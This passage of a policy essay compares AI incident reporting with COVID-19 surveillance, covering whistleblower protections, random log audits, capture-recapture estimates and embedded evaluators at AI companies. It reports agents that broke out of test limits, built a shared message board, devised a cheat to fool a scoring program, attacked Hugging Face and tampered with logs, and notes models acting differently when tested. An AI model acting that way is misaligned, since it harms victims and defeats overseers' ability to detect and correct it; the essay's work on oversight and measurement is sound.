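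Whistleblower protection raises the chance that a hidden incident will be discovered. A company is less likely to hide an incident if any of 50 engineers could report it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

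California's protection is narrow, however. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone in another department who notices an escaped agent may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Employees of outside testing companies don't qualify either. Even a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger involves a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 narrowly defines it, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who found the agents' first message board at OpenAI might have struggled to show either. Broader protection has drawbacks too, because employees can misread what they see or reveal trade secrets, and colleagues may put less in writing if they expect it to be shared outside the company.

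Penalties for late or false reports make silence less attractive, but if a report one day late brings the same fine as no report, a company that misses the deadline has a reason to say nothing. The fine should therefore grow with the delay and always stay well below the fine for concealment. Penalties for false statements should apply only when the company knew, or should have known, that the statements were false, because early reports will contain honest mistakes.

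*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests another form of financial pressure for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. This avoids having to collect a fine after a long court case, but the deposit would have to be large to influence the biggest companies, and smaller developers might not be able to afford it.

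Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies aggregate or anonymise reports, so that governments can learn from problems without punishing the company that looked for them. This could work for common events, such as agents that try to cheat on tests. It offers little protection for unusual ones, because there are few frontier developers and the details would often identify the company. An authority also can't ask an anonymous reporter for the logs. NASA deals with this by collecting pilots' names, calling them if it has questions, and removing the names before sharing the reports. An independent body could do the same for AI developers.

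The best remedy depends on the kind of event. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary ones for the rest, partly because broad or ambiguous duties could discourage participation. California's mandatory category proved too narrow for the incidents of 2026, but there is still good reason to treat severe and minor events differently. When an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim may notice, so a large penalty for silence can deter some companies from hiding it, and full immunity would be unfair to the victim. A near miss inside a company might have a 1% chance of becoming known outside it, so a penalty would have to be at least 99 times the cost of reporting to make reporting the cheaper choice. Legislators would do better to lower that cost by keeping reports of near misses confidential and barring their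 use as evidence against the company that filed them.

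## Checking reports against independent measurement

Penalties and legal protections may persuade companies to report more incidents, but a regulator can't tell from the reports alone whether these policies have worked. It also needs a measure of incidents that doesn't depend on companies deciding to report them.

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year, and developers detect 300 of them and report 150. A stricter law that makes developers report everything they detect would raise the number of reports from 150 to 300. The other 700 would still be undetected, and no one could tell from the reports that they had happened.

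A larger set of biased data can be more misleading than a smaller one because it looks more precise. *Slow data public health* (Chiolero, Tancredi and Ioannidis, 2023) gives the example of surveys on Facebook that received about 250,000 responses a week. Their margins of error were tiny, but they put the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose 17 percentage points above the CDC's figure. More responses reduce random error, but not the bias that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

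### Testing people at random

England could check its COVID-19 case counts against tests given to people who had not requested them. From April 2020 to March 2023, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) chose private households at random, mostly from a commercial address list, and tested the people who agreed to take part. Participants gave swabs weekly for the first month and then about once a month, whether or not they felt ill.

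A swab survey measures prevalence, the share of people who are infected at a given time. To estimate new infections, researchers also need to know how long people test positive:

new infections per day ≈ prevalence ÷ average days a person tests positive

If 2% of people test positive and the average infection is detectable for ten days, about 0.2% of the population catches the virus each day. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* (2026) applied a more exact version of this method to 451,079 survey participants in England. It estimates that 7.7% of the population was infected between May and early December 2020, and 46.3% in 15 weeks in early 2022, when the BA.2 form of Omicron was dominant. Free testing ended for most people in England during those 15 weeks, which made case counts much less useful, but the survey continued as before.

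The survey had weaknesses too. Only about 13% of households chosen from the address list took part, and it left out hospitals and care homes. Researchers can adjust for differences in age, sex and region, but probably not for a tendency of cautious people to volunteer. The estimates also depend heavily on how long people are assumed to test positive. When the researchers instead used durations from frequent testing of American basketball players and staff, their estimate for the Delta wave rose from 23.0% to 35.1%, although that data included only 238 people who had tested positive.

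Imperial College London ran a second survey, REACT-1, from May 2020 to March 2022. For each round, it invited a new random sample of people from the National Health Service's patient register and posted swabs to those who agreed. According to *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic*, each round aimed for between 95,000 and 175,000 people. Because the two surveys chose people from different lists, a large disagreement between them would have suggested a problem with at least one.

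Both surveys had to be large because infection was sometimes rare. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a sample of 1,000 will contain one infected person on average, and often none. In October 2020, the ONS planned to test 150,000 people in England every two weeks, which would find about 150 infections at that prevalence.

### Antibodies, sewage and excess deaths

The ONS survey began almost three months after Britain's first recorded case, so swabs couldn't measure most of the first wave. Antibodies remain in the blood after an infection ends, so the researchers could use them to estimate earlier infections. From a random subsample of 3,298 participants, they estimated that 6.3% of people in England (95% interval 4.7% to 8.1%), or about 3.5 million, had been infected by 1 May 2020. The whole United Kingdom had confirmed only about 177,000 cases by then, so the official count included at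 most about one in 20 of England's infections.

Antibody surveys become harder to interpret later in an epidemic. Antibody levels fall over time, so a survey can miss old infections, and a positive result doesn't show when the person was infected. To tell infection from vaccination, laboratories can look for a type of antibody that the vaccines don't trigger, but Lipsitch and colleagues note that vaccinated people don't reliably develop it when infected. *Missing science* (Bhatia, Sledge and Baral, 2022) reports that the CDC published national antibody estimates for the United States based on samples from commercial laboratories. Such samples come from people having blood taken for other reasons, who may not be typical of the population.

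Infected people also shed the virus into sewage, even if they never take a test. Sampling sewage is a cheap way to see whether infections in a town are rising, but it is hard to convert the amount of virus into a number of infected people. *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England* used the ONS survey for local estimates of how many people were infected, so even this check relied partly on random testing. Lipsitch and colleagues add that sewage sampling doesn't show who is infected and misses the roughly one-fifth of American households that use septic systems.

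Excess deaths are deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. If a country normally has 10,000 deaths in a month and records 13,000, it has 3,000 excess deaths, even if doctors attributed only 1,000 to COVID-19. In May 2022 the WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, compared with about 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. This method can reveal deaths that doctors misdiagnosed or officials concealed. But it also counts people who died because hospitals were full, and it subtracts deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as those from influenza. Many countries don't register all deaths, so the WHO had to estimate part of the total with models.

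### News of an outbreak in Wuhan

An independent source can also provide the first warning. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan from public sources, not from a notification by China's government. Its office in China found a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and its monitoring platform picked up a post about the same cluster on ProMED, an email service where health workers share news of outbreaks. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January.

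Open-source monitoring of this kind can't produce reliable totals, because it depends on what people publish. It worked here because local officials had already posted something. If they had said nothing publicly, the WHO would have had to rely on social media rumours.

### Estimating what two sources both missed

When no random survey exists, two incomplete lists can sometimes give an estimate of the total. The method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Epidemiologists do the same with overlapping lists of patients:

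N = n₁ × n₂ / m

N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events on each list, and m is the number on both.

Suppose developers report 40 break-ins by AI agents in a year, victims report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the victims' 30 break-ins, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all break-ins, the total is 100 (40 × 30 / 12). The two lists contain only 58 different break-ins, so about 42 would be on neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95% range for the total is roughly 65 to 130 because the overlap is so small.

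The most important assumption is that the two sources are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more or less likely than any other event to be on the other list. This assumption could easily fail for AI incidents. If victims report mainly because a developer has warned them, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. With 20 break-ins on both lists instead of 12, for example, it would fall to 60. If developers leave out incidents that victims have already made public, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

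The lists also have to use the same definition of an incident, and someone must be able to tell when two reports describe the same incident, which a shared incident number would make easier. Even then, the method can't count break-ins that neither developers nor victims could notice.

### What exists for AI

The table matches each pandemic check with its nearest AI equivalent.

| Disease check | AI equivalent | Position in December 2026 |
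|---|---|---|
| Random household testing | Outsiders audit a random sample of agent logs | No regular audits; METR is due to sample one OpenAI training run |
| Antibody surveys | Searches of stored logs for past incidents | Companies have searched their own logs |
| Sewage sampling | Cloud hosts look for unusual traffic from agents | Not required by the frontier AI laws |
| Excess deaths | Comparing total losses, such as those from cyberattacks, with the level expected without AI | No agreed baseline |
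| Open-source monitoring | Public databases built from news | Several exist |
| Laboratories reporting as well as doctors | Victims and contractors reporting as well as developers | Mostly voluntary |
| Officials inspecting hospital records | Outside assessors working inside companies | At Anthropic and OpenAI, by agreement |
| Government laboratories retesting samples | Governments testing models | AISI does this; the EU's AI Office has the legal power to |

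Government tests can check what a developer reports about a model's capabilities, but they don't measure how many incidents occur in use. An AI equivalent of excess deaths is the least promising of these checks, because deaths are fairly predictable and most rich countries record nearly all of them, whereas losses from cyberattacks vary widely and many victims keep them secret.

### Random audits of agent logs

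A random audit would be the closest equivalent to the ONS survey. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 40 million tasks in a quarter. An auditor examines 100,000 of them at random and finds 20 in which an agent broke out of its limits. The estimated total for the quarter is 8,000 such tasks, with a 95% range of about 5,000 to 12,000. If the developer had reported 2,000, ascertainment would be around 25%.

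Random sampling works badly for very rare events. Anthropic's first search in July 2026 found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. An auditor who examined 10,000 of those runs at random would have had an 80% chance of missing all three. For serious incidents, a better method would be to search every run automatically, have people read any that look suspicious, and check a random sample of the rest to estimate what the search misses.

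An auditor sampling logs doesn't face refusals, as a household survey does, but some logs may be missing from the list the auditor samples from. Anthropic, for example, accidentally left a set of runs out of its first search. An auditor could check for gaps by comparing the list with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills.

METR's agreement with OpenAI is the closest thing so far to such an audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let METR sample training runs, test runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. This could reveal a lot about one model's training, but it won't produce an incident rate for the whole company.

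### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI staff, supports this. On 8 May, a day after a new training run began, an agent discovered that it could write files to a shared software store. Other agents were soon leaving messages there, and on 26 May agents gained indirect access to the internet. An assessor reading samples of that training run might have noticed this in May, but that might not have been enough, since OpenAI's later removal of the messages didn't prevent the attack.

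Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

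Giving assessors better access doesn't always mean that the public learns more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic removed much more from METR's October assessment of its research, saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and it will probably arise more often as assessors see more.

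In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower than that promise.

| Assessor | Main task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
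| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying the inside of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's restriction is serious because an internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public will not. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo has six people at OpenAI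 for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Von Arx's point about messages is strong because staff messages from the day of an incident can show who noticed a problem and what they did about it, whereas an incident report gives the company's considered account.

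Some critics doubt that assessors chosen by a company can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR disclosed its ties and the redactions, which is some evidence of good faith. But Gyges is right that an assessor who can lose access at any time is in a weak position. The ONS didn't need a hospital's permission to swab people at home, and an AI assessor with a legal right of entry would be similarly hard to exclude.

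### Victims as a second reporter

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and disclosed it five days before OpenAI took responsibility in the statement covered by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). According to Willison, OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they had already been revoked because they were used in the attack.

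In its technical report, OpenAI says that it detected its models' unexpected behaviour and investigated. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways the agents first got access and how they moved through Hugging Face's systems, and gives examples of the commands they ran. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI could see that its agents had misbehaved, and Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but neither could see everything that happened. An authority with both accounts could check one against the other, as a health department can compare a doctor's report with a laboratory's.

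Victims won't notice every break-in. Hugging Face is a technology company, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact about its break-ins hadn't noticed anything. A victim may also be unable to tell an AI agent from a human hacker, or to identify the agent's developer, so a reporting form should accept "unknown" as the attacker. Cloud hosts could help identify the attacker, since they can often connect suspicious traffic to a customer's account.

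Cal OES can currently choose whether to review the reports it receives from organisations that agents have attacked. California could easily make this review mandatory, which would give the state a second list to compare with developers' reports.

### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are the closest AI equivalents of ProMED. Both depend on news stories, so they can't serve as independent sources for capture-recapture. They also differ in what they record. In the chatbot and self-harm example from Mengesha and colleagues, the OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025 and the AI Incident Database had 12. After the researchers removed duplicates and stories about general patterns from the 77, three individual cases remained, compared with their estimate of 4 million conversations.

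News-based records are useful as a minimum count of incidents and as a source of detail about particular cases. But they tend to include dramatic events reported in English and miss harms that are gradual or private. Researchers could compare these records with mandatory reports only for driverless cars, and the two hardly matched.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, AI Incident Database founder Sean McGregor (2026) writes that after eight years, companies and governments have not collected and shared incident data as he had hoped. He blames companies' fear of lawsuits and governments' lack of infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale. The nonprofit that runs the database asks readers for donations, but McGregor gives no figures for its income or costs. The public record of AI harm therefore depends partly on an organisation whose funding could run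 out.

McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because they already have ways to share information about security flaws and the politics are easier. This would leave out many harms, including those from chatbots, but it suits the break-ins of 2026 well. Organisations often already report cyberattacks to a national cybersecurity agency. If the agency asked on its form whether an AI agent might have been involved, its records could become the second list needed for capture-recapture.

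## Where disease reporting is a poor model for AI

Nowcasting, random testing and capture-recapture work well for infections. AI incidents differ from infections in who reports them, how similar they are to each other, whether anyone can stop them, and whether measuring them changes them. Each difference weakens some, but not all, of the lessons from COVID-19.

### Who does the reporting

Thousands of doctors and laboratories report disease in the United States, and they rarely caused the cases they report. The main exceptions are infections that spread inside hospitals, such as *Candida auris*, where a report may embarrass the hospital that files it. There are very few frontier AI developers, and they nearly always report on their own systems, so their reports may embarrass them in the same way.

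If one of 1,000 similar clinics stops reporting, the total falls by 0.1%, but if one of five similar AI developers stops, it falls by 20%. Corrections for late reports, such as nowcasting, need a stable average delay, and with five reporters, one company's new legal team could suddenly change that average. But an agency can phone five companies in a morning and ask each one what it has found.

AI reporting still needs a second source, especially when the main source is describing its own product. Aviation shows what extra reporters can add. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives reports of about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, according to an estimate cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7% that others have already filed.

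Disease reporting is also a better comparison once other businesses build an AI model into their products, because those businesses see the harm and didn't train the model. In a European Commission poll from the same study, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A law that requires reports only from AI developers may therefore miss most complaints.

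### One case or a hundred

Measles cases are similar enough that counting them is useful. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, the 20 visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face have little in common except that AI agents were responsible, so counting them as three incidents doesn't help anyone prevent another.

A close study of one incident can show what led to it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned about the Hugging Face attack from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the hacking test, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The attack grew out of that effort. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace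 investigation* (2026) adds that the agent that created the message board handed its work to a successor as its computing budget ran down.

Another developer could use these details to check whether its agents can share files between separate test environments or fool its scoring program. It might not think of either check after reading a hundred one-line entries in a database. Cotra also wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. If so, waiting for enough similar attacks to calculate a rate would be a mistake.

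But a single investigation can't show how common a problem is. METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data automatically, partly to learn how often similar incidents occurred, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The resulting count would still need a denominator and an estimate of missed incidents. Counts are also useful for frequent events of one kind, such as agents cheating on a particular test. A single total for all AI incidents, like the daily case counts of 2020, would be much less useful.

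### Whether anyone can stop it

Health officials spent much of the pandemic trying to predict where COVID-19 would spread, because they could slow it but couldn't stop it. A frontier AI model, unlike a virus, has an owner, who can disconnect its agents, retrain it or withdraw it. Similarly, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving when one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

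Forecasts therefore matter less for frontier AI, and early notice matters more. An AI incident report should also include what the developer has changed to prevent a repeat, which a disease report doesn't need. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan fixes and following up to make sure they carry them out.

Fixes to an AI model may be incomplete, however. Software companies can often patch a security flaw, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* describes AI safety incidents as probabilistic and harder to address in the model itself. Suppose retraining reduces some dangerous behaviour from one run in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If the developer then tests the model 1,000 times, it will probably see no incidents, but there was also about a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs of the old model. The lesson about denominators still applies, because a regulator can't judge the fix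 without knowing how many times the developer ran the model before and after it.

### Whether measurement changes the result

Unlike a virus, some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs. Matias and Zhang write that science lacks reliable methods for dealing with models that have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. This problem weakens any method that treats a test's sensitivity as fixed, as well as random audits of logs, because an auditor has to assume that the agents didn't alter the sampled entries.

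Viruses can evade a test too, though only by chance. A mutation in the Alpha variant of COVID-19 kept a widely used PCR test from detecting one of its three genetic targets. Laboratories could still find the virus from the other two, and they used the missing target to track the variant's spread. AI investigators have even more reason to use several kinds of evidence. An agent that can change its own logs may not be able to change the victim's server records or the cloud provider's bills.

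### Deepfakes and other tools with no operator

Disease surveillance is a better model for software that anyone can copy and run, such as programs that make deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. Many of these programs are free on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. If their creators deleted them, thousands of copies would remain.

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so they estimated use of the technology from GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks. They added up the stars for eight popular face-swapping and voice-cloning projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake", then looked for lasting changes in the adjusted incident data.

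The researchers found that the signal rose in March 2022 and stayed higher, on average, for the remaining 43 months of their data. They call the problem "endemic", epidemiologists' word for a disease that is always present in a population. They argue that it persists because no company controls the tools and no regulator can recall them.

Deepfake incidents recorded in the database rose from about 0.2 or 0.3 a month before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards. The evidence about risk per use is much weaker, because a star doesn't show whether anyone used the program, and one user can make thousands of deepfakes. In the last eight months of the data, incidents reached a record 13.2 a month, but the signal adjusted for stars fell almost to its historical average because the number of stars had grown so much. Either the tools had become less harmful per user or stars had stopped being a good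 measure of use.

The date of the change is uncertain too. The researchers link it to the release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but they also list Roop as the cause of a "viral explosion" in 2023. When they varied how quickly old stars lost weight, the date moved to September 2021 or February 2022. They also chose to describe the problem as "unmitigated", though the same 43 months count as "endemic and mitigated" under the six-phase scheme they used for driverless cars.

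The paper reports that a TikTok policy from August 2020 reduced the risk, while later international agreements had no detectable effect. The comparison covers only the three months before the policy and the three months after, when the database was recording roughly one deepfake incident every three or four months. That is far too few incidents to show that the policy worked, although an effect is plausible because platforms can remove deepfakes.

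An AI-powered computer worm would resemble a disease even more closely. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. No developer could switch such a worm off. Each infected computer would be a similar, countable case, and its owner could report it even though someone else caused the problem.

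For these tools, the lessons about large numbers of reporters and random samples apply almost unchanged. A video platform could check a random sample of uploads for deepfakes, for example, and banks could report fraud that uses cloned voices. American pesticide reporting similarly draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and hospitals, because none of them sees every poisoning.

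The original developer still needs to test an open model's dangerous capabilities before release, because it can't recall the model afterward. It needs to run these tests with safeguards off, because users can remove them.

### Four other systems to borrow from

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* reviews reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that few systems try to both learn from incidents and punish those responsible, because a company that expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer information. AI may therefore need separate systems for reports used to learn from incidents and reports used to punish companies.

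| Existing system | AI reports it suits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disease notification | Misuse of openly released tools; frequent failures of one kind | Measuring how much people use the tools |
| Confidential aviation reporting | Near misses inside a developer | Persuading rival companies to take part |
| Accident investigation | Rare, serious incidents such as break-ins | Getting full access to the evidence |
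| Drug and device reporting | Harm to people who use AI products | Telling cause from coincidence |
| Cyber incident reporting | Stolen weights and attacks on other organisations | Overlapping rules |

None of these systems is well suited to reporting training compute or capabilities, because neither is an event. A compute figure is more like an entry in a company's accounts, which an auditor can check against bills and other records. Capability results are more like the trial data a drug company must submit before it can sell a new drug.

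NASA's confidential reporting scheme for pilots and other aviation workers has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. The FAA involved the industry early in the design, which helped people trust the scheme. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 American railway companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI developers might also decline to join a voluntary scheme, because they compete fiercely and have almost no trade unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes. But a government would need to persuade perhaps ten frontier developers, not 800 railways. The potential benefit is large because most safety incidents do no harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

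**Accident investigation.** *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. The break-ins of 2026 prompted new calls for one (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, companies are more willing to cooperate with the National Transportation Safety Board because it isn't a regulator and because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

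An AI investigator could have an advantage over a plane crash investigator, because they could rerun an AI agent 1,000 times with one setting changed. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour. This requires much more access than METR had at OpenAI. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should compel access when an incident is severe enough.

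The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from patients, doctors and manufacturers. By one estimate, device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in its central database because the law requires them to. Two FDA definitions from drug trials would be useful for AI reporting. A "suspected adverse reaction" needs only a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the harm, so nobody has to prove the cause before reporting. An event is "unexpected" if the document listing the drug's known risks doesn't mention it, or doesn't mention it at that severity.

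An AI developer's system card could serve as that list. If the card already described attempts to cheat on tests, the developer could include further attempts in a quarterly total, but a new kind of behaviour would need its own report. Arnold and Llerena want AI reporting laws to use the word "unexpected", and this would make that word much easier to apply.

However, reports of suspected harm are easy to misread. During the pandemic, many people treated deaths reported to the American vaccine safety database as deaths caused by COVID-19 vaccines. If a million elderly people are vaccinated in one week, hundreds will die the next week of causes unrelated to the vaccine. Similarly, some users of a popular chatbot will harm themselves for reasons unrelated to it, so regulators would need to compare users with similar people who don't use it.

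Cyber incident reporting suits stolen weights and attacks by AI agents because the victims and other likely targets need a quick warning. Some evidence also suggests that mandatory reporting prevents harm. Kesari, cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where the law made companies tell the state attorney general about data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief also took the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

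American cyber reporting is also fragmented, with at least 45 requirements from 22 federal agencies. It mainly covers outsiders attacking a company's systems, whereas an AI developer's own agent may be the attacker. The Hugging Face attack was a security incident for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI, so a form designed only for security incidents or only for safety failures would have left out part of what happened.

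Developers shouldn't have to work out which reporting system an incident belongs to before they report it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and passes them to the agencies responsible. A shared online form could do the same for AI incidents.
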